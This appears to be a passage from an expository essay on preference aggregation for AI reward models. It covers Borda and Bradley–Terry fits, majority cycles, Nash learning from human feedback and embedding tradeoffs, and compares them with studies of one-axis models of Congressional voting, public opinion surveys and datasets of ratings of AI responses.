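It is less clear whether this is a bad result. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability, so it picks compromises that no group strongly objects to and ranks polarizing responses lower. In the example on the line, the response at 0.5 is everybody's first or second choice, while two raters put the response at 0 last. The usual complaint is that this favours bland responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that models can come to feel like "the safe average" because of the loss function alone, without deliberate safety training.

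Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda, which they cannot do under majority voting on a line. If the three raters at 0 reversed their order of the other three responses, their favourite would win with 9 points, against 8, 7 and 6 for the others.

### Which comparisons go into the data

A Borda score is an average over alternatives, so it depends on which alternatives the developers include and how often. These usually come from a language model, which tends to reword the same few answers many times. With the same five raters and candidates at −0.2, 0, 0.5 and 0.8, the response at 0 leads the one at 0.5 by 11 to 9. If the developers add two near-copies of the response at 0.8, the one at 0.5 leads by 19 to 17, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed and the response at 0.8 can't win in either case.

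Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in 2025 that Bradley–Terry is sensitive to near-copies in this way and proposed a remedy, which Halpern and colleagues describe. Each candidate gets a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies split the weight that one of them would have had alone. Adding a paraphrase then barely changes the scores. But the weights depend on how the developers choose to measure closeness.

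### Two standards of fit

We might require two things of a scalar reward. The weaker requirement is that y score higher than z whenever most raters prefer y to z. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no vote is tied, such a reward exists if and only if there is no majority cycle. The example of three raters in the plane showed why a cycle rules it out. If there is no cycle, the majority preferences put the responses in a consistent order, and any set of scores that decreases along that order satisfies the requirement.

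Checking groups of three is enough to detect cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument reduces longer cycles to cycles of three.

The stronger standard requires the reward to reproduce the actual shares. Under Bradley–Terry, r(y) − r(z) must equal the log-odds of preferring y to z, log(P(y, z)/P(z, y)). These differences add up to zero around any loop of three responses, because each score is added once and subtracted once. So the cycle sum, which is the total of the log-odds around the loop, must also be zero. Conversely, if every cycle sum is zero, we can pick any response as a baseline and score the others by their log-odds against it, and the scores will match all the shares.

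Preferences can meet the first standard and fail the second, even on one axis. Let A, B and C lie on a line in that order, with 55% of raters ranking them A, B, C, another 5% B, A, C, another 10% B, C, A, and the remaining 30% C, B, A. Then 55% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. There is no cycle. The cycle sum is

log(0.55/0.45) + log(0.70/0.30) + log(0.40/0.60) ≈ 0.20 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.64

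Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. Given the first two percentages, a Bradley–Terry model could fit all three exactly only if 74% of raters preferred A to C. The best fit gives A and B the same score and C a lower one, so it predicts 50% for A over B and 65% for each of the other two comparisons. Each prediction is five points off, and the majority's preference for A over B is lost.

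The problem is not specific to these numbers. When raters always pick the nearer response, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers A to C, and everyone who prefers A to C also prefers B to C. The share preferring A to C must therefore lie between the share preferring A to B and the share preferring B to C. If A beats B and B beats C, it would have to be larger than both under Bradley–Terry, so an exact fit is impossible. The same argument applies if C beats B and B beats A. Barring ties, an exact fit is possible only if the middle response beats both of its neighbours, as response M does among the three political groups in the first section.

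With four responses A, B, C and D on a line, an exact fit is impossible without ties. B is the middle of A, B and C, so it would have to score higher than C, but C is the middle of B, C and D, so it would have to score higher than B. A scalar reward therefore gets the preference shares wrong even when one axis describes the population perfectly. Randomness in people's choices can reduce this error. If all raters had the same ideal point and differed only by chance, Bradley–Terry could fit them exactly, but then there would be no lasting disagreement to describe.

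### Do cycles become inevitable with more responses?

Liu and colleagues also ask how likely a cycle is. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and when they drew the shares of raters holding each ranking at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. For n responses and a fixed number of raters, at least three, the probability of at least one cycle under their assumptions is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

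They assume that each rater independently draws a ranking from what they call the Luce model. Every response has a positive weight. A rater chooses a first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive numbers as n grows. If all weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

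The result is easiest to understand with three raters and equal weights. For any three responses, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings form a cycle, or one in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples that are independent of each other, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. With 300 responses it is at least 99.7%. The actual chances are higher because 30 responses contain 4,060 triples when overlapping ones are included.

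A majority winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows, though more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its probability falls like 1/√n with three raters and nearly like 1/n with many. With three raters, quadrupling the number of responses therefore roughly halves the chance of a majority winner.

The probability of a cycle depends heavily on which rankings raters are assumed to have. The Luce model gives every ranking some probability, whereas single-peaked preferences rule out almost all of them. With n responses on a given line, a rater must rank one of the two end responses last, one of the two ends of what remains second to last, and so on. That allows 2^(n−1) of the n! possible rankings, or 512 of 3,628,800 for ten responses. If an odd number of raters all have rankings of this kind, the probability of a cycle is zero however many responses there are. Liu and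 colleagues show that a majority winner remains unlikely when a minority of raters have arbitrary rankings, but their result still requires more than half to follow the Luce model.

A second feature of the model weakens the conclusion. A rater prefers y to z with probability equal to y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithms of the weights as scores. A scalar reward therefore fits the whole population perfectly, and the cycles come from having few raters. When three people judge hundreds of responses of similar quality, some majorities favor the lower-weight response by chance. If the weights differ, adding raters removes the cycles among any fixed set of responses. If the weights are all equal, cycles can persist, but only among votes close to 50–50, where it hardly matters which response wins.

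The theorem is a good reason to distrust majority labels from small panels. It doesn't show that large populations have cyclic preferences, or that a scalar reward summarizes those populations' preferences poorly. Liu and colleagues themselves point out that labelers usually rank only a few responses and that training usually stops before it converges.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an alternative that doesn't give each response a score. Developers instead train a model to predict the probability that a rater prefers one response to another. Because these predictions don't have to be derived from individual scores, the model can represent cyclic preferences. Developers then set up a game in which two language models answer the same prompts, and train each to produce responses that raters would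 prefer to the other's. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model could do better by changing its behavior alone. A model at equilibrium has the highest possible probability of being preferred to whichever opponent does best against it.

An equilibrium always exists if the models can randomize among responses. For the three raters in the plane, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2–1, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. Always giving the same response would lose to one of the others. When the margins in such a cycle differ, each response's share is proportional to the margin in the vote between the other two. Halpern and colleagues note that, with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the original model, the equilibrium is the same as a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965.

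Liu and colleagues prove that if no vote is tied, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a majority winner, and that response is the winner. If the compromise D is added to the three cycling responses, the model always gives D, even though A, B and C still cycle. With an odd number of raters on a line, the equilibrium is the median rater's favourite among the candidates. In the four-response example, this is the response at 0, which Bradley–Terry ranks second.

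The random mixing, which they present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only in a limited sense. If 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium always chooses that response. A large minority on a left–right issue gains no share of the output by being large, because mixing comes from cycles. Even a response in a cycle may get no share. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives three of them a third each and never uses the fourth. Mixing also doesn't match responses to people, so a rater who likes A is as likely to get C as anyone else.

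A better argument for Nash learning concerns how much people benefit on average. Comparisons don't show how strongly anyone prefers one response, so every rule risks choosing something with low average benefit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), whose results Halpern and colleagues summarize, studied the worst case. They assume that each rater has a hidden value between 0 and 1 for each response, and chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula in which a number η sets how reliably the higher value wins. For large η, a fully optimized reward model can fall short of the best achievable average by a factor of at least about η, but never by more than the order of η². For Nash learning the factor is at most about η/2, and no rule that uses a single anonymous comparison from each rater can guarantee a smaller one. These bounds describe the worst-case populations, so they don't show which method does better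 on typical data.

### Scores that depend on learned features

So far, each response has had its own free score. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes the score from features of the text. It can then contradict a preference that every rater shares. Suppose a model's score must be proportional to a response's length, and every rater ranks an 800-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 200-word answer last. Two of the three comparisons favour the longer answer, by wide gaps in length, so training gives length a positive weight. The model then ranks the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, although every rater preferred the reverse. Bradley–Terry always respects unanimous preferences when scores are free. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that Bradley–Terry and a wide family of other loss functions can violate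 them when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy extended this result to richer models.

Better features would solve the problem in that example, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that such features also have a drawback. They study the common design in which a language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final component turns the embedding into a score. Responses with the same embedding must get the same score. A richer embedding distinguishes more responses, but it also exposes more comparisons that may not fit any scalar reward.

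They measure how far a reward model falls short of a perfect predictor, one that knows the exact share of raters on each side of every comparison. For each pair of responses, let p be the true share, q the share the reward model predicts, and p̃ the average of p over all pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from this one. The excess loss then splits exactly in two:

excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ q)

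KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the extra loss from predicting with the second probability when the first is true, and is zero if they are equal. The first term is the embedding loss, which comes from giving different responses the same embedding. The second is the agreement cost, which comes from reducing the distinctions that remain in the embedding to one score per response. The split is exact because q is the same for all pairs with the same embeddings, and p̃ is the average of p over those pairs.

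The agreement cost is zero when the embedding maps all responses to the same point, because every p̃ is then 50% and equal scores predict that exactly. An embedding that distinguishes every response has no embedding loss, so any excess loss is agreement cost.

Their example has three responses with two yes-or-no features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. If the embedding keeps only the first feature, the first and third responses have the same embedding and must get equal scores, even though two thirds of raters prefer the third. If it keeps both features, all three responses have different embeddings, but no scores can match the shares because the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

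With both features, the model does best by giving all three responses the same score and predicting 50% every time, so the agreement cost is 0.057 per comparison of two different responses. With one feature, the average p̃ is 50% for every pair, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057. The total is the same in both cases, so adding the second feature moves the loss from the embedding term to the agreement term without making the model worse.

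Agreement cost can also arise without a cycle. In the earlier example with shares of 55%, 70% and 60%, an embedding that distinguishes all three responses leaves an agreement cost of about 0.005 per comparison. This is about a tenth of the cycle's agreement cost, which suggests that failing the exact standard of fit can be a minor problem when the majorities are consistent.

### The lower bound

Dong and colleagues also prove a minimum for the excess loss:

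excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) · P̄, with ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ))

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. P̄ is the probability that three randomly drawn responses, as seen through the embedding, form a cycle in which every majority exceeds 50% by at least δ. Cycles that contain a lopsided vote get a smaller weight. We can choose δ, and a larger value counts only strong cycles but makes each one count for more.

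The proof of the second term uses the cycle sum. Around any three responses, the reward's score differences add up to zero, so if the log-odds add up to something else, the prediction errors must add up to the difference. For a given total, the loss from these errors is smallest when they are spread evenly, and even then it grows with the square of the cycle sum.

As the embedding gains dimensions while keeping all its earlier distinctions, e never rises. Dong and colleagues also show that P̄ has a lower bound that never falls. They conclude that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be suboptimal. But these are lower bounds on the two terms, and the actual loss need not follow them. In the three-response example, adding a second feature lowers the bound per comparison of different responses from 0.056 to 0.018, but the actual loss stays at 0.057.

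The bound also applies only to rewards whose predictions are no further from 50% than the shares they fit. The best fit to the 55–70–60 example violates this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild, because it predicts 65% where the true share is 60%.

### What the experiments measure

Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on simulated raters and on three sets of human data: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot dialogues). They converted ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences, used pretrained text encoders to embed each item, and varied the number of embedding dimensions. For each embedding, they grouped the items it couldn't distinguish and fitted one score per group.

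On all three datasets, adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The same pattern appeared with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference data without a separate reward model.

The first two trends fit the theory, but the third needs another explanation. If each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions of the smaller one, any set of scores that was possible before is still possible, because the scores don't have to depend on the new distinctions. The lowest achievable excess loss therefore can't rise as dimensions are added. Where the measured total rises, the fitted scores must have been worse than the best achievable ones.

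The fitting procedure could produce such a gap. The researchers used gradient descent, which improves the scores in small steps, and made the steps smaller over time. A finer embedding has more groups and therefore more scores to adjust, so the procedure may have stopped before the scores reached their best values. The DPO tests involved no fitting at this stage. The researchers took a fixed language model, calculated the rewards its behavior implied, and averaged them within each group, so a good fit was not guaranteed at any dimension.

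A smaller embedding can still be the better choice in practice. Training time is limited, and a model with many features may overfit, learning patterns in its training data that don't carry over to new comparisons. These experiments don't measure overfitting, because the researchers calculated the losses on the full datasets rather than on held-out comparisons.

Joint training of the embedding and the reward doesn't reliably find a good balance either. Dong and colleagues analyze a process in which each round makes high-scoring responses more common in the data and then refits the model. Neither term is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next, and the process stabilizes only when all remaining responses have the same score. Over ten rounds on simulated data, the total excess loss rose.

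The dimensions of the embedding describe responses, and the score is the same for every rater. So even if the optimum really were, say, eight dimensions, that would not mean that people disagree along eight axes. To learn how many axes are needed to describe the raters' disagreement, researchers have to look at how each person's choices vary from one question to the next.

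## Votes and opinion surveys: how much one political axis explains

Legislatures keep unusually good records of disagreement. Members of the US Congress vote yes or no on hundreds of questions a year under their own names, and the records go back to 1789. Political scientists have long disagreed about how many dimensions are needed to explain these votes, and their arguments also apply to raters.

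### Finding an axis in votes

The standard method is NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It is an ideal point model in which each legislator has one position and each vote has two, one for the policy if the yes side wins and one for the policy if it loses. If a bill would put policy at 0.2 on a line and its defeat would leave policy at −0.6, members to the right of the midpoint, −0.2, should vote yes and the rest should vote no.

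Since real legislators don't always follow such a rule, the model predicts probabilities:

P(yes) = σ(u(yes) − u(no)), with u = βe^(−d²/8)

Here d is the legislator's distance from an outcome, and β sets how closely votes follow positions. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores that depend on who is voting. The value u falls with distance along a bell curve, so differences between options far from a legislator matter little to that legislator. *Patterns of Congressional Voting* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1990) gives the example of Edward Kennedy, a liberal senator, who might see little difference between a conservative proposal and a very conservative one, while the very conservative Jesse Helms might see a large difference.

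All the positions are unknown at the start, so the program first counts how often each pair of legislators voted the same way and places those who often agreed close together. It then keeps the legislators' positions fixed and moves the two outcomes of each vote to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Next it keeps the outcomes fixed and moves the legislators, then adjusts β. It repeats these adjustments until the positions almost stop changing. The program uses neither party labels nor the content of bills, so researchers interpret the axis afterwards by looking at where each legislator ended up.

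### What one axis predicts in Congress

Poole and Rosenthal applied the method to 70,234 votes from 1789 to 1985, comprising more than ten million individual choices. They left out votes in which fewer than 2.5% of voters were on the losing side. In the Senate, one axis correctly classified 80.0% of choices, two axes 83.6% and three axes 84.1%.

Most votes in Congress are lopsided, however, so guessing that every member voted with the winning side would be right about 66% of the time. A fairer measure is the proportional reduction in error, which is the share of those wrong guesses that the model eliminates. Guessing the winning side gets 34 of every 100 choices wrong and a one-axis model gets 20 wrong, so one axis removes 41% of the errors. Two axes remove 52%.

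The second axis mattered far more in some periods than in others. House votes on civil rights are the clearest case.

| House | Civil rights votes, out of all votes | Correct with one axis | Errors removed | Correct with two axes | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–42 | 8 of 152 | 80% | −1% | 95% | 73% |
| 1957–58 | 6 of 193 | 70% | 1% | 92% | 73% |
| 1963–64 | 7 of 232 | 77% | 33% | 94% | 82% |
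| 1977–78 | 6 of 1,540 | 81% | 56% | 81% | 58% |

In 1941–42 the main axis predicted 80% of these choices correctly, which was no better than guessing that everyone voted with the majority. Southern Democrats opposed northern members of their own party on civil rights, and a single line from Democrats to Republicans could not represent that split. By the late 1970s, the second axis added almost nothing.

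Predicting votes on slavery required a second axis from the late 1830s to 1846. From 1847 to 1852, even two axes fitted those votes less well. The issue then moved onto the main axis, which correctly classified 92% of choices on slavery in 1853–54. Poole and Rosenthal think slavery probably defined the main axis by then, so a single axis can keep predicting votes well while its meaning changes. *About the project*, on Voteview, the website that now publishes NOMINATE scores, also lists currency, nativism and lifestyle issues among those the second axis has picked up.

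With two axes, the votes determine the distances between legislators but not the directions of the axes. For the decades after 1945, an analyst can call one axis economic and the other regional or social, or rotate both by 45 degrees to get a liberal–conservative axis and a party-loyalty axis without changing the predictions.

Kenneth Koford objected in 1989 that one axis will classify votes fairly well even if there are several, because few votes run exactly at right angles to it. Poole and Rosenthal calculated that if legislators were spread evenly over a disc and always voted for the nearer outcome, a single axis would classify 79% of choices correctly. The figure is 75% for three equally important dimensions and 69% for nine.

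The expected 79% is close to the 80% they observed, but it doesn't allow for voting errors. Their two-axis model misclassifies 16.5% of real choices, and including errors at that rate lowers the expected figure for one axis to 69%. They conclude that the main axis must be much more important than any other. However, the calculation assumes that legislators are spread evenly, while members of two parties tend to form two clusters.

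Predicting a new vote is a harder test than fitting old ones. Poole and Rosenthal forecast the Senate's 1987 vote on Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, using positions estimated from 1985 votes together with two senators' announcements to place the dividing point between supporters and opponents. The forecast was right for 93 of 100 senators. But only two Democrats and six Republicans broke with their parties, so guessing from party membership alone would have been right for 92.

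### Two parties can make many dimensions look like one

Suppose Democrats are all at −3 on taxes and Republicans are all at +3. On guns, each party is split evenly between −1 and +1. A bill changes both policies, and members support it if their two positions add up to more than zero. The totals are −4 and −2 for Democrats and +2 and +4 for Republicans, so the vote follows party lines exactly. It still does if guns count twice as much as taxes, because the totals are then −5, −1, +1 and +5. The vote doesn't reveal that members of each party disagree about guns.

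Now suppose another bill gives the two issues equal weight, but a member needs a total of only −3 or higher to support it. Every Republican votes yes, and the Democrats split according to their views on guns. An analyst who looked only at Democrats would see the second dimension clearly.

In *Polarization and Ideology*, Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) tested this mechanism on simulated legislatures. Each had 101 members in two parties, who voted on 525 randomly generated proposals. Members' views varied independently on up to 20 issues, with a standard deviation of 1 within each party, and the party averages differed on no more than four issues. When the averages did not differ, one axis fitted as well as it does in the real Senate only with one to three issues.

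One axis fitted that well even with 15 issues when the gap between the party averages was 3, and further axes added as little as they do in the real Senate. The effect was weaker if the parties differed on only one issue. A gap of 3 is modest by American standards. The Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarized since World War II, resembled a simulation with a gap of 3 or 4.

Analyzing each party separately largely solved the problem in the simulations, because the fit of one axis then depended on the number of issues and hardly at all on the gap between the parties. In the Senate from 1945 to 2010, one axis came to fit the whole chamber much better over time, but its fit within each party showed no such trend. Aldrich and colleagues take this as evidence that the parties moved apart while the number of dimensions stayed about the same.

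This test relies on views within each party staying equally spread out as the parties separate. If the parties also became more uniform, chance would have more influence on the votes that still divided them, and one axis could fit those votes badly even if there were only one real dimension. Aldrich and colleagues also accept that one or two axes predict much of what legislators do, but they object to treating good prediction as evidence that legislators have few distinct preferences.

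Parties can also produce a single axis by organizing votes. Aldrich and colleagues cite Jeffery Jenkins's research on the Confederate Congress, which lacked strong parties and where this simple structure largely disappeared. Raters may take cues from the party they support, but they have no party leaders to enforce agreement.

### Pooling votes can hide a dimension

In a hypothetical legislature, 90 of 100 votes follow party lines exactly. The other ten concern a farm bill and divide rural members from urban ones, and each party is half rural and half urban. A party axis correctly predicts all of the choices on the first 90 votes and half of those on the farm bill, so it is 95% accurate overall. A second, rural-urban axis would add only five percentage points, so an analyst might well leave it out, even though it predicts every choice on the farm bill.

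The civil rights votes of 1957–58 were an even smaller share of the total, at six out of 193. A kind of disagreement that affects 3% of the prompts in preference data would be just as easy to miss, since a model could get half of those comparisons wrong and lose only 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

*The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* (Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl, 2016) analyzed votes from 1955 to 2008 by bill and by policy area. It found that complex voting patterns were the norm for individual bills. As more votes were pooled, fewer dimensions appeared and the liberal–conservative axis looked more dominant.

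Small sets of votes have the opposite problem, because ten axes can fit any ten votes perfectly, including members' mistakes. Poole and Rosenthal used larger sets, dividing the 1,540 votes of the 1977–78 House by subject into four groups of at least 229 votes and estimating a separate axis for each. The distances between members on these axes correlated at 0.72 to 0.91, so members who were far apart on one subject were usually far apart on the others. This is good evidence against four unrelated dimensions, but a wide gap between the parties would also produce high correlations, and each group still combines votes on many bills.

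Floor votes also cover only some of what legislators wanted to propose, and a disagreement that never reaches a vote can't affect the estimated axis. In *Setting the Legislative Agenda*, Talbert and Potoski examine cosponsored bills as well as floor votes, and argue that the shape of the agenda changes during the legislative process.

### The public

Raters come from the general public, whose opinions fit a single axis much less well than legislators' votes do. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse started a long debate about whether most citizens have organized opinions on policy, or even stable ones. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, measured how organized and how stable these opinions are.

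They used a survey by David Broockman, who asked Americans 13 policy questions in January 2014 and again in late February. Of the 1,137 people who answered the first time, 513 also answered the second. Each question offered seven specific policies, ordered from one political side to the other. The middle option was current policy, and the options on either side of it were the typical Democratic and Republican positions.

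The model treats each answer as a sum of three parts:

answer = b·x + v + e

Here x is the person's position on a single axis, b is how strongly that position affects their answer, v is the part of their lasting view on the issue that the axis doesn't predict, and e is everything that differs between the two interviews. If x has a variance of 1, the axis accounts for a share b²/(b² + var(v) + var(e)) of the variation in answers.

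Asking each question twice makes it possible to separate these parts. A person's answers to different questions are related only through x, but their two answers to the same question share both x and v. On average across the questions, the axis accounted for 14% of the variation, lasting personal views for 42% and instability for 45% (the figures are rounded). People's January and February answers to a typical question would therefore have a correlation of about 0.55, compared with only 0.14 for answers to two different typical questions.

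To compare these shares with the results for Congress, we can roughly convert them into the fraction of answers predicted correctly. If a yes-or-no question divides people evenly and all three parts of the variation follow bell curves, an axis that explains a share s of the variation correctly predicts a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π of the answers. For s = 14%, this is 62%. Someone who knew all of a person's lasting views would predict only about 77% of the answers correctly, because the rest of the variation doesn't last six weeks. In the Senate, one axis classified 79% of choices correctly on votes where the losing side had at least 40%.

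Broockman also surveyed state legislators. On the questions that both groups answered, one axis explained 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens, so the questions are not the reason for the low figure among citizens.

Adding a second axis raised the share of variation that the axes explained from 14% to 24% and left the share due to instability unchanged. Some of what had looked like personal opinion was therefore a second pattern that many people shared. But about a third of all variation was still stable and specific to one issue, so two axes left more than half of the variation in people's lasting views unexplained.

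Issues also varied widely around the average. The axis best explained opinions on Medicare, taxes, social security and health care, which all concern the size of government. Opinions on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but a person's other answers barely predicted them. Opinions on labour unions were the least stable.

Lauderdale and colleagues split respondents in half by their scores on a political knowledge test. One axis explained 23% of the variation in opinions in the more knowledgeable half and 12% in the other. Instability accounted for 38% and 51%, and lasting personal views for the remaining 39% and 37%. The better-informed people therefore had more consistent and more ideological opinions, but their opinions were about as idiosyncratic as everyone else's.

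The best axis also differed between the more and less knowledgeable halves of respondents. Opinions on guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions in the less knowledgeable half, but some of the worst in the more knowledgeable half. A single axis fitted to everyone would combine these two patterns.

These shares depend on the survey. Reducing each question to three options (current policy, a move to the left or a move to the right) raised the axis's share to 20%, and the whole increase came from the share due to instability. People were evidently surer about which direction they wanted than about how far to go. All the issues were prominent, and Lauderdale and colleagues expect less-known issues to produce more instability and smaller shares for the other two parts. Six weeks is also long enough for some people to change their minds, and the model can't distinguish real changes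 of mind from careless answers, which some raters of AI responses also give.

The same three researchers later studied Britain, using a large panel survey from 2018–19. In *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty, 2026), they compare three accounts of voters. The first is that a few ideological dimensions organize people's opinions. The second is that most people have no meaningful opinions on most issues. The third, which they defend, is that people form real opinions on different sets of issues, in combinations that ideology doesn't predict. They find some truth in all three, but conclude that idiosyncratic opinions are widespread and significantly affect political choices.

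The issues that an axis explains best may not be the ones people care about most. *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2020) asked people in Britain to choose between packages that departed from their preferred policies in different ways. Across 34 issues, people gave more weight to questions that divide social liberals from social conservatives than to economic ones. The death penalty mattered a good deal to them, although it was not under political debate at the time. An axis based on economic left and right could therefore predict many answers and still miss the disagreements that decide which package someone prefers.

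If one axis decided every vote in a referendum, people at the median would always be on the winning side. California voted on 28 statewide propositions in 1990, and Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker found that none of roughly 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County had voted for the winning side on all 28. They don't consider this surprising, since 28 yes-or-no votes can be combined in more than 268 million ways. Random departures from a single axis could also explain the result, so it only rules out an axis that determines every vote.

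### How often majorities form cycles

Majority cycles are rare in elections with many voters and few candidates, even though weakly organized opinions might be expected to produce many of them. Such cycles can arise once preferences don't fit on a line. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann extracted 883 three-candidate contests from real ranked ballots, each with 350 to 1,957 voters, and found cycles in 0.7% of them. Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune examined 189 ranked-choice elections held in the United States from 2004 to 2022 and found one cycle, in a 2021 race for a seat on the Minneapolis City Council.

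Another cycle occurred in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. One of its three majorities was 11,370 to 11,322, so the cycle would have disappeared if 25 voters in that majority had ranked the two candidates the other way around.

Cycles are more common in smaller groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, checked 10,354 nonpolitical polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least ten votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Adrian Van Deemen combined 37 earlier studies of 265 elections, large and small, and counted 25 cycles, or 9.4%. That rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to report an election if it contains a cycle.

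The low rates of voting cycles don't show that voters differ along only one dimension. Samuel Merrill simulated elections with 201 voters and five candidates in two and four dimensions, and cycles appeared in 2% or fewer of them. With only five candidates, one is usually close enough to the middle to beat each of the others.

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued that voting does not reveal a will of the people, because cycles are common enough that phrases like "what the majority wants" often refer to nothing. One of Riker's examples was the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to ban slavery in territory gained from Mexico. Riker reconstructed House members' preferences and concluded that their majorities formed a cycle. Such reconstructions are open to dispute because legislators vote on only a few of the possible pairs of options, and the historian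 has to infer the rest.

Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles rarely arise in practice. Mackie's evidence included laboratory experiments in which groups voting by majority rule settled on stable outcomes, although the theorems seemed to predict endless change. Ingham objects in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013) that this confuses cycles in people's preferences at a single moment, which the theorems are about, with cycles in which a group keeps changing its decision. The experimenters had deliberately given participants preferences with no majority winner, so a stable outcome showed only that a group can stop voting while a majority would still prefer something else.

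Ingham also points out that surveys can find a majority winner only among a manageable number of options, while many political decisions have a practically unlimited number. For example, if three people divide a dollar by majority vote, any division can be outvoted, because two of them can gain by splitting some of the third person's share. Majority cycles could therefore be rare in elections but frequent in budget decisions.

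Preference data has something in common with both votes and opinion surveys. Raters usually compare a few finished responses, as voters compare candidates, but a language model can always write another response.

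## Ratings of AI responses: how much raters' politics explains

The simplest test for politics in ratings of AI responses, comparing the average ratings of liberals and conservatives, can miss a political axis completely. Suppose both groups rate ten responses, five leaning left and five leaning right, and everyone gives a 5 to the responses from their own side and a 1 to the others. Both groups average 3, although politics determines every rating. The comparison can also find a difference where there is no axis. If conservatives give every response one point more than liberals do, the averages differ, but both groups rank the responses in the same order, so knowing a rater's politics doesn't help predict which of two responses they prefer.

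Better evidence would come from the pattern of the ratings. A researcher would put them in a table, with a row for each rater and a column for each response, and use only the ratings to find the direction along which raters differ most. That direction would count as a political axis if raters' positions on it matched their politics and helped predict ratings that the researcher had held back. NOMINATE similarly finds its axis from votes alone. Such analyses are rarely published for AI responses, even for datasets such as PRISM and DICES that treat disagreement among raters as information.

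### What the datasets can show

One reason is that few datasets are suitable. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced the best-known collection of ratings with detailed information about the raters. In a survey, participants first answered questions about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted AI to behave. They then wrote their own prompts and rated responses from up to four models on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the interface hid the underlying scores of 1 to 100 so that the numbers wouldn't influence people. Participants continued the conversation with their favourite model, rating two new responses at each turn.

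PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so they mostly rated different responses. If religious participants give higher scores, they may have different tastes or may have asked easier questions. PRISM also doesn't record politics. A participant's profile reproduced in *Drift* (2025) lists age, gender, education, employment, marital status, religion and ethnicity, but no party or ideology. *Drift* adds that each person contributed at most 50 usable items, too few for a reliable reward model of that person's preferences.

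Other collections have similar gaps. Only two of the four annotation datasets that *Who and What?* (2026) analyzes record annotators' politics. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected the political positions of 7,434 Americans, but each person rated only four of 1,600 responses. Two randomly chosen participants have about a 1% chance of having rated any of the same responses, so there is very little overlap to show who agrees with whom.

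Eldagla and colleagues came closest to searching for axes in ordinary preference data, and they found no reliable benefit from giving raters their own directions in PRISM or Community Alignment. The Community Alignment test is more informative because its 200 raters had a median of 225 comparisons each. A pretrained reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices correctly, and adding a direction shared by all raters raised this to 67%. Adding personal directions changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, whether the model had one underlying direction or 20. Limiting the test to the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons didn't help either.

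With a single underlying direction, the model could represent opposing preferences by giving some raters negative weights. Only 13 of 1,000 weights were negative (200 raters, each fitted five times). The direction that best predicted choices was therefore something nearly all raters liked, such as general quality, rather than something they disagreed about.

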